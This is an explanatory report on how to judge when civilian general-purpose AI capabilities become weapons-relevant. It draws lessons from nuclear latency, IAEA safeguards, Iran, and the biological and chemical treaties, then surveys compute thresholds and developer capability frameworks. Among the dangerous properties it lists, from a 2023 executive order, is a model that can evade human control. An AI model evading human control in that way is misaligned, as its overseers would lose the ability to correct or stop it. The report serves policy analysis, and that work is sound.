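# Judging when dual-use general AI capabilities reach a weapons-relevant threshold

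## What does it mean to reach a weapons-relevant threshold without a weapons programme?

Companies build general-purpose AI models for civilian work such as programming, medicine, logistics and scientific research, but some of these models' capabilities would also help someone make or use a weapon. Governments have dealt with this overlap before in nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the nuclear case. It is an open question whether AI capabilities developed under civilian labels could reach a weapons-relevant level without anyone running a weapons programme, and how an outsider could tell.

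Suppose two states have the same models, the same number of chips and equally good engineers, but only one state's leaders intend to use them for weapons. An outsider who counts the chips and tests the models will get the same results in both states. If she judges the states by these results alone, she will either wrongly accuse one or miss the other's plans for weapons. More counting will not help her, because the states differ only in what their leaders have decided.

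A weapons-relevant threshold is the level at which a capability would materially help an actor to make or use a weapon, whether or not anyone plans to. A state can therefore cross it without a weapons programme, meaning an organised effort that someone in authority has ordered, staffed and funded. It is harder to say what counts as material help, and what to conclude about a state that has crossed the threshold.

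### The basic terms

Capability is what an actor or system can do, as tests or resources show. A model that finds flaws in unfamiliar software has a capability, whoever runs it. Intent is what an actor has decided or plans to do with a capability, as when a defence minister orders a team to use that model to attack a neighbouring country's power grid.

"Dual-use" has two senses, and writers on AI switch between them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses the term for technology with both civilian and military applications, and notes that almost all technology qualifies to some degree. For example, a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. In the second sense, a dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, whether or not any of them are military. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its network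 or help a criminal gang break in. Disputes between states mostly concern the first sense, while worries about what a stranger might do with a chatbot concern the second.

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many different tasks and easily move to new ones. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) distinguishes today's large models from older, narrower machine learning by this ease of switching. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could also support battlefield triage.

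Latency is having the means to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. A country is latent if, for example, it has no bomb but has a space-rocket industry and a plant that recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel. Writers disagree about whether the word should also cover intent. The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* calls for a definition that covers both capability and intent. Specialists at a 2014 meeting in Washington recognised that latency by itself implies nothing about intentions, according to Pilat's summary in *Report of a Workshop on Nuclear Latency*. Their usage is more helpful because it leaves intent as a separate question with its own evidence.

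Hedging is keeping latency on purpose, so that the option of a weapon stays open. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* uses the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. A government that keeps a loss-making plutonium plant open because a future cabinet might want a bomb is hedging, while one that keeps it open to protect local jobs is only latent. One participant at the Washington meeting defined hedging more strictly, as involving further work beyond acquiring the materials, such as weaponisation activities. That further work leaves physical traces, whereas under the looser definition outsiders may be unable to tell a hedger from a state that is only latent.

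Conversion time is the time an actor needs to turn a civilian capability into a usable weapon once it has decided to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the term more narrowly, for the step from nuclear material to the metal parts of a device, and assumes that everything else is ready. It estimates that this step takes one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds and one to three months from plutonium in spent fuel. For AI, Hickey includes the time needed for military research, pairing the model with hardware, testing, and fitting it to existing defence systems. He argues that the longer this work takes, the easier it is to tell civilian from military use.

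### Japan as the standard case of latency

Japan is the usual example. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) calls it the clearest case of a country that built a large civilian nuclear industry, accumulated separated plutonium and acquired the industrial capacity to build weapons quickly, while remaining formally non-nuclear. The physicist Panofsky had earlier made the general point in *Capability versus intent* (2007) that some steps in the peaceful use of nuclear energy, above all enriching uranium and recovering plutonium, greatly shorten the lead time to a weapon.

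Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026). About 9.9 tonnes was in Japan and the rest was in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. Official policy forbids holding plutonium without a specific purpose and aims to shrink the stock, though Japanese reactors consumed none of it in 2025. The government publishes the figures every year, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

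In March 2026 the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, described the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium as enough for about 5,500 warheads, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). Dividing the whole stock by 8 kilograms, the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out the making of one device, gives almost exactly that number. The count therefore includes the four-fifths of the stock that was in Europe. The claim is partisan, and it is also an example of a rival judging by capability alone.

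Less partisan observers disagree too. Hughes (2008) denies that Japan has put a hedging strategy into practice, though he grants that the door to a Japanese bomb "remains ajar" and that Japan's leaders have kept domestic law from being much of an obstacle. IRSEM, a French military research institute, concludes that Tokyo cultivates its latency and uses it for diplomatic leverage. Samuels and Schoff cite the scholar Mike Mochizuki, who thought it made sense for Japan to retain at least a latent capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) finds motive and means in both Japan and South Korea, but no preliminary steps by their leaders towards more active hedging. One participant at the Washington meeting held that Japan had never decided to develop weapons and had pursued nuclear technology for industry and prestige. The disagreement is over why successive cabinets wanted the plants, and decades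 of unusually open bookkeeping have not settled it.

Most states with the means to build nuclear weapons have not done so, which is some reason not to treat latency as evidence of a plan. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons and thirty-two others that have at some time had a latent capacity, which they define as a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. It is doubtful how far this pattern applies to AI. Enrichment and reprocessing are specialised industries that most countries never acquire, while governments have ordinary economic reasons to use AI in everything they run. If most advanced economies come to have a latent AI weapons capability, latency will no longer distinguish the few that deserve a closer look.

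### Three things that "covert" can mean

A state may secretly build a facility that it had a duty to report, which the IAEA calls an undeclared facility. Carlson, in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* (2015), observes that until recent years the cases that arose among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took this form, with little or no direct link to their declared civilian programmes. The AI counterpart would be a data centre that appears in no register. Such a site may be hard to find, but once someone finds it, the concealment is itself evidence because the owner has to explain it.

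A facility may also operate openly while its purpose is hidden. Vaynman and Volpe describe the fear that an adversary will use peaceful activity to "cheat in plain sight". For example, a national laboratory might train a model for drug discovery, publish its results and welcome visitors, while a ministry has secretly told its director to prepare the model for weapons work. Visitors would learn little from the machines. But the decision would leave orders, budgets and people who know about it, so an intercepted message or a defector could expose it.

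A state can also build up a capability entirely in the open without having decided whether to use it for military purposes. Carlson calls the nuclear version "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state runs a programme under inspection as a peaceful one and could use it to break out to weapons production if and when it so decides. "Covert" is an awkward word for this, since the state hides nothing.

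A build-up by a state that has not decided whether to make weapons is the hardest kind to judge, because there may be no plan to discover. Pilat records one meeting participant's view that Iran, as of 2014, had not yet decided to develop nuclear weapons. According to this participant, some in Iranian politics favoured weaponisation, others favoured the "Japan model", and latency had emerged as the compromise. Others at the meeting disagreed. But if he was right, even a spy with full access to the Iranian government would have found a disagreement, and could not have reported either that Iran had a weapons programme or that it would never have one.

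A government's denial that it plans to build a weapon is less informative here than it would be elsewhere, because the denial can be true and the government can still form a plan two years later, under new leaders or after a neighbour's test. The workshop participants noted that the motives of many states have changed over time. An undecided state's behaviour may also look ordinary. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend that Europe acquire "AI latency", the capacity to build a good-enough model quickly if it lost access to foreign ones. They mean latency in AI itself and do not propose it as a route to any weapon. It requires, among other things, shared computing, strategic datasets and a pool of engineers who can adapt models, and they stress that all of it is worth its cost in peacetime. A state that wanted to keep a military option open would invest in much the same things and could give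 the same reasons.

Work on weaponisation or delivery can still point to intent, though Pilat's summary describes this indicator as one of "low visibility and high ambiguity". Without that evidence, the remaining questions are how long conversion would take once somebody decided to do it, and whether an outsider would notice in time.

### States, companies and armed groups

The two imaginary states had the same resources. Real actors have different resources, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to another.

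A state can supply most of what an AI model lacks, including laboratories, materials, test ranges, delivery systems and the legal power to command people. It may also already employ weapons scientists, in which case a model that only provides knowledge they already have adds little. For a state, then, AI reaches the threshold when it substantially shortens the time needed to convert general capabilities into a weapon, or makes possible a kind of weapon the state could not build before.

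A company that develops AI has the models, chips and engineers, but it usually has no weapon and doesn't want one. The threshold therefore concerns mainly what the model could do for somebody else, such as a customer, a thief or a government that takes control of it, rather than whether the company intends harm. Hickey notes, however, that a developer's choice of partners, such as a defence department, influences what outsiders think it intends.

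An armed group's hostility may be publicly known, but the group tends to lack skill, equipment and time. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's or group's performance at a harmful task. Modest help could matter to people with no training, provided it helps with a step that was stopping them.

The specialists in Washington discussed whether "latent" is the right word for companies and armed groups and reached no consensus. A claim that a model "has crossed the threshold" is therefore incomplete until it states which actor it applies to and what that actor could already do without the model.

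### Why inspectors can weigh plutonium but not AI

Nuclear thresholds are easier to judge because plutonium is a physical substance that can be measured the same way in any country and cannot be copied. Accountants can therefore record how much there is and check their records against the measured stock. In 2025 the measured stock at Japan's reprocessing plants fell short of the records by 3.2 kilograms out of roughly 3.8 tonnes, less than a tenth of one per cent. Japan's Cabinet Office explains that such gaps may arise from measurement error or from powder that sticks to equipment. Because physics determines how much plutonium a weapon needs, inspectors can also agree on an amount that should worry them.

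AI capability has no such unit. Chips are countable, and Hickey rates computing power as the most promising of the three main inputs to watch, ahead of data and algorithms. But better algorithms draw more performance from the same chips, and he points out that these gains are hard to quantify because there is no single measure of performance. The new kinds of problem that a model can solve are even harder to quantify. A test score records how one version of a model did on one set of tasks, and further training on specialised data may change the result. There is also no accepted formula for working out from a score how close someone is to a weapon, because that depends on who is using the model and what else they have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole,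 mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon system.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because nobody has measured nuclear latency as a whole either. The workshop participants found it difficult to characterise, and it includes engineers' practical know-how, which cannot be weighed. Inspectors weigh fissile material because it is the one ingredient every nuclear weapon needs. A comparable unit for AI would require a similarly essential ingredient. Computing power is the nearest candidate, but as Hickey's own example shows, the computing power a country allocates to climate modelling can equally well run simulations for military planning.

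## How do nuclear, biological and chemical rules judge civilian capability?

Diplomats negotiating the older weapons treaties also had to deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. They could not ban it, because most governments wanted electricity, vaccines, fertiliser and plastics. For nuclear technology, they banned the weapon, and inspectors count the material that could be used to make one. For biology and chemistry, they made the legality of a substance depend largely on its intended use.

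### The nuclear treaty bans the weapon and permits the means

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, every other member promises not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in manufacturing them. Article IV affirms every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Neither article limits how close this peaceful work may bring a country to being able to build a weapon.

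William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told senators in 1968 how his government read Article II. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not violate it, so long as the work was under international inspection. Building a prototype device or making components that have no use except in a nuclear explosive would violate it. For activities between these cases, facts showing that the purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation.

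A government could build an enrichment plant, declare it, admit inspectors and privately hope that the plant will one day let it build a bomb. On Foster's reading, the plant would be lawful. If the hope became known, it would count against the government, but lawyers could still argue over whether hope without any weapons work amounts to manufacture. The government could also leave the treaty with three months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

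### How quantities become an inspection timetable

Because the law permits the plants, inspectors concentrate on what goes in and out of them. The Chinese count of Japan's plutonium assumed 8 kilograms per warhead, which is the amount the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium. The agency sets such an amount for each kind of nuclear material and allows for losses in manufacturing, so the amounts are larger than the physics alone would require. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors watch over about 250,000 significant quantities worldwide.

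The IAEA also estimates a "conversion time", a term it defines narrowly, for each material. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) pairs these estimates with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
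| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection goal determines how often inspectors visit. If a research centre holds 30 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh, highly enriched fuel, inspectors need to check it about once a month. They can check fresh low-enriched fuel for power stations once a year, because the uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The agency may relax these intervals for a country in which it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

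Even by the agency's own estimates, a monthly inspection could come too late. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after one inspection could finish weapon components nearly three weeks before the next. The estimates assume that the state has everything else ready, including tested non-nuclear parts. Few states would be so well prepared, but the agency makes this assumption because it cannot rule such preparations out.

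Measurement error is a bigger problem. The 3.2-kilogram shortfall at Japan's reprocessing plants was less than half a significant quantity. But Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1 per cent error on that amount would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, such as diverting declared spent fuel and secretly recovering the plutonium, it does not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them. It adapts inspections to each country using six factors, which include technical capabilities and record of cooperation but not motives. For most countries, it defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove what a government wanted. The agency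 has grounds to act if nobody can account for 8 kilograms of plutonium.

### Section T and work without nuclear material

Fissile material is only part of a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers therefore also restricted weaponisation, the work of turning material into a device. In Section T of the text, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, Iran promised to stay out of four kinds of activity:

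- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- systems, suitable for a nuclear device, that detonate explosives at several points
- high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment suitable for developing such a device
- explosively driven neutron sources

Laboratories and armies also use fast cameras to study ordinary explosives. A commission of the parties could therefore approve non-nuclear uses of the cameras and the detonation systems, subject to monitoring. Iran had no such exemption for the computer models or the neutron sources.

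*There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) ranked these limits among the most innovative parts of the deal. The deal's opponents argued that the IAEA lacked the authority or the means to verify them. Blanc replied that this objection concerned the inspectors' powers, not Iran's compliance. He was right about the logic, but a promise reassures Iran's neighbours less if inspectors can't verify it.

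Computer modelling was the hardest of the four to check. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* argues that modelling is valuable to a weapons designer and easy to disguise with cover stories. If the agency suspected banned work at an undeclared site, the deal allowed 14 days to agree on access, another 7 for the commission to advise and 3 more for Iran to comply. That 24-day delay may not matter much with uranium, which tends to leave traces in a building, but an engineer can delete or move a simulation in an afternoon.

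### What the 2007 estimate counted as a weapons programme

In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint judgement, on Iran's nuclear intentions and capabilities. In its first sentence, they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes the uproar when the government published the main findings that December. President Bush called the language "eye-popping", since his administration was then campaigning for sanctions against Iran.

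A footnote to the sentence defined the programme as weapon design, weaponisation, and any covert conversion or enrichment of uranium, leaving out Iran's declared civil conversion and enrichment. The analysts could not have written "halted" without that exclusion, because Iran was openly enriching uranium in defiance of the Security Council. Under this definition, the same centrifuge would count towards a weapons programme if Iran hid it but not if Iran declared it.

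The agencies judged that Iran had stopped a weapons programme but added, with moderate to high confidence, that it was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. According to Treverton, both the footnote and the second judgement were overlooked in the furore. He thinks the agencies should have either assessed the civilian and military work together or opened with a plain warning that they were leaving out the civilian work. He also reports that senior intelligence officials were still repeating the main findings in early 2012.

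The narrow definition was useful for judging whether Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb, which a president could learn from evidence about weapons design but not from the centrifuges. To judge how soon Iran could have a bomb, though, he needed to know about the centrifuges above all. The agencies had some sense of this difference. In a note on the estimate's scope, ODNI (2007), the office that oversees them, cautioned that a ten-year outlook suits capabilities better than intentions.

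Whether a programme has "halted" depends on how much work counts as a programme. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes two streams of activity after 2003. One was overt and had a plausible civilian rationale. The other was covert, smaller than before but still coordinated, and meant to fill technical gaps and preserve what the scientists had learned. According to the IAEA, computer modelling relevant to weapons continued until 2009. An analyst could use the same evidence to describe this work as either the remains of a programme or a continuing one with a smaller budget.

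### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. Israel and the United States then bombed the main enrichment sites, and the agency withdrew its staff. A second war began in February 2026. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

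The unverified stock includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports a similar estimate from Grossi, who said the stock could allow Iran to build up to ten bombs if it decided to weaponise, but that this did not mean it had one. The agency aimed to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but it has now gone about seventeen months without verifying the stock.

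In 2025 Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station that month, but it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and was never the main worry.

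None of this proves that Iran is building a weapon. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a text of the November report, stressed that the agency had said it could not verify and had not found a diversion. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in October Grossi saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also hard to interpret. Iran says that normal inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes. Grossi replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations on its own. He may well be right about the law, but a government that expects more bombing has a reason to conceal its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of Iran's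 plans than it would be in peacetime, when it would strongly suggest that the government had something to hide.

### Biological and chemical law asks what a substance is for

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production or stockpiling of biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose.

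Under these rules, the same substance can be lawful or banned depending on why someone has it. A clinic may keep botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, because doctors use tiny doses of it to treat muscle spasms. If the clinic's owner kept the same vial to poison soldiers, it would be a biological weapon. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and today factories use it in large amounts to make plastics.

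The chemical treaty's drafters defined chemical weapons by purpose partly because a list goes out of date. The treaty's lists of substances, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and where inspectors look, not what counts as a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon, although no agent of that family was then on the schedules. Member states added such agents the following year.

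Under a rule like this, an accuser has to establish somebody's purpose. Quantity can help, since a clinic would struggle to justify holding several kilograms of botulinum toxin. It helps less in biology than in chemistry, because living agents multiply and a small lawful sample can become a large stock. The biological treaty also lacks an inspectorate like the chemical treaty's. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

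### Biopreparat and Iraq

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Two years later it set up Biopreparat, which outwardly belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Its institutes made vaccines and other medical products, but they also worked on biological weapons for the Ministry of Defence, as Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, recounts in *Biohazard* (1999).

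Western governments had suspicions but could not prove them. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this explanation plausible until fieldwork in the 1990s traced the outbreak to the laboratory. Biopreparat stayed largely hidden until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain and told officials what the institutes were for. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991 and saw that the plants were large and oddly equipped. Their hosts still offered civilian explanations for the equipment, and the experts needed an insider's account to know its purpose.

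The failure over Iraq was the opposite, an overestimate. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The White House released a paper based on this estimate, which became a central argument in Congress's debate about going to war. The invading forces found no such weapons. Treverton recalls that a presidential commission later called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

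One of the disputes concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts took them for centrifuge parts, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought them better suited to artillery rockets. The CIA's reading had some basis, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991. But given that record, analysts could treat almost any ambiguous purchase as a sign of a weapons programme, and a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. The IAEA, which had inspectors in Iraq, judged better. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

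The Iraq Survey Group, the search team that the United States sent in after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended. The analysts had therefore judged his intentions more accurately than his arsenal, and their mistake was to infer that he had weapons because he wanted them.

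### Does latency lead to weapons, deter rivals or provoke attack?

Political scientists disagree about whether latency tempts governments to seek weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that such programmes add technical capacity but also attract scrutiny and raise the cost of sanctions. The two studies measure different things, since a country can receive nuclear help without running a power programme.

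Levite's work on hedging suggests why the link between capability and weapons might be weak. A government that hedges can tell its generals and its allies that they have what they wanted. Sagan had already argued, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), that states seek the bomb for security, for domestic political reasons or for its symbolic value. A plant that produces fissile material gives a government none of these motives, although the people who run it may come to lobby for using it.

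Other work examines how latency affects a country's rivals. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Volpe argues that a state can extract concessions by threatening to build a bomb. Rivals won't believe the threat if the state has too little capability, but if it has too much, they won't believe its promise to stop, and they gain little by making a deal. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that latency can deter rivals and bring influence, but can also set off conflict and arms races. He argues that the outcome depends largely on whether the state shows restraint.

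Iran had about ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium and was still attacked in 2025 and again in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the view that latency reliably deters. Volpe and Fuhrmann could both answer that Iran had passed the point at which its promises of restraint were credible. That answer is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they could say in advance where the point lies. Israel also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme. If she is right, treating a state's ability to build a weapon as a plan to build one can help lead it to adopt such a plan.

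Statistical studies will probably not show soon whether nuclear latency makes war more likely. Countries often acquire latency because they already have dangerous neighbours, so if one later fights a war, it is hard to tell whether its enrichment plant or the existing threat led to it.

### Which of these tests could work for AI?

The significant quantity transfers poorly to AI models. It works for plutonium because diverted material is missing from the store. If an engineer copies the AI model behind a hospital's appointment system for a weapons laboratory, the original keeps running in the hospital. An inspector would find nothing missing, so the rule about material removed "for purposes unknown" would not apply. A form of accounting might work for chips, but it would not show what anyone ran on them.

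Comparing conversion time with detection time does not require a physical quantity, so the same comparison could be made for AI. Assessors could estimate how long a state would need to turn a civilian model into part of a working weapon, and whether outsiders would check often enough to notice. That estimate would be hard to keep current. The IAEA printed the same conversion times in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries because the chemistry of plutonium had not changed, but an estimate for AI might be wrong within months of a new model's release.

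A list of forbidden activities like Section T could also work, at least for the last steps towards a weapon. Simulating a nuclear explosive is the same activity whether a physicist or an AI model writes the code, and the ban on it does not depend on how capable the model is. Verification would be at least as hard as it was in Iran, again because the work can be done on ordinary computers under a cover story.

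The general purpose criterion would be easier to adopt as a law for AI than to apply as a test. A government could ban developing or holding an AI system for use in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the ban would cover systems not yet invented. Of the criterion's "types and quantities", quantity is the harder to judge. Several kilograms of botulinum toxin are too much for any clinic, but no comparable amount of general AI capability is too much for a civilian economy. Type is more promising, because a model trained on weapons-test data, or connected to equipment with no civilian use, would be difficult to explain as civilian, as Biopreparat's test chambers were. A general model that a ministry has merely earmarked for later military use has no such features, so an outsider would need the orders, the budget or a defector like Pasechnik to identify its purpose.

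## What level of general AI capability is weapons-relevant?

Governments and AI companies have already set thresholds for general AI capability. Some are based on inputs, which in practice means the computing power used to train a model. Others are based on how well the model performs on tasks related to weapons or cyberattacks. Officials can apply an input threshold before the model exists, using only the developer's plans and a count of its chips. Evaluators can't test performance until there is a model, and the results depend partly on their skill.

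### Counting computing power

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first official American threshold. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and works in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would be. The order's examples were models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful automated cyberattacks, or that evade human control.

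The order used "dual-use" in the broader sense, which covers harm of any kind. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block access to the dangerous capabilities.

Companies could not easily tell from this definition which models to report, so the order also provisionally required them to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time. This is a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

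Companies also had to report the location of any cluster of chips that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take a few weeks. The order covered companies that were developing a large model or showed an intent to develop one, whether or not they intended to make a weapon.

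President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), but input thresholds remain in other laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure of 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

All these numbers measure training compute, which is becoming a poorer guide to capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. A user who gives a model more time to think can get better results with no increase in training compute. Gupta and Reddie are among those who argue against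 compute thresholds altogether.

In June 2026 the US government moved to judging AI models by their tested performance, at least for cyberattacks. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer their models for assessment and give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, but Trump ruled out using the order to create a licensing requirement. Outsiders can't check the threshold because the tests are classified. Nobody has announced a similar process for biology or for nuclear weapons.

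### What the developers' thresholds measure

The most detailed public thresholds come from AI developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

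Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table gives Anthropic's definitions as of spring 2026 and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Who gets the help |
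|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | A novice with a basic technical background |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole making of a threat with laboratory equipment | An expert, or no human at all |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Any attacker short of time or staff |
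| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and run a novel attack from a general goal | Anyone able to state the goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential | People with, for instance, a science degree |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help to make and use weapons far worse than past catastrophes | For instance, a moderately funded team with expert support |
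| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give enough help to add severe harm in set scenarios | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Not specified |

A developer can cross any of these thresholds without wanting a weapon or knowing anyone who wants one. OpenAI and Anthropic train models to be good at biology because drug companies and hospitals will pay for it. If an evaluator finds that a model would also help someone poison people, the evaluator factors that into the model's rating.

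None of the thresholds measures what a model would add to a state weapons programme. Most concern people who lack skill or money, and OpenAI describes the danger at its High biological level as terrorism by non-state actors. The levels for experts are more relevant to states, but evaluators compare an expert who has the model with an expert who doesn't, whereas a state has institutes, test ranges and decades of classified results. No developer publishes an estimate of how much its model would shorten a state's conversion time.

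### The ratings since September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI had never before rated a model higher than High.

OpenAI placed several more models at that level within three months. On 27 October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical for cyber, to paying users and software developers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's own example of a job for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per token, the unit of text by which OpenAI charges. OpenAI kept the protections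 it had built for Astra, which are meant to stop ordinary customers from using the dangerous capabilities. Still, a company that wanted only a cheaper bookkeeping assistant would now be buying a model at the highest cyber level OpenAI has defined.

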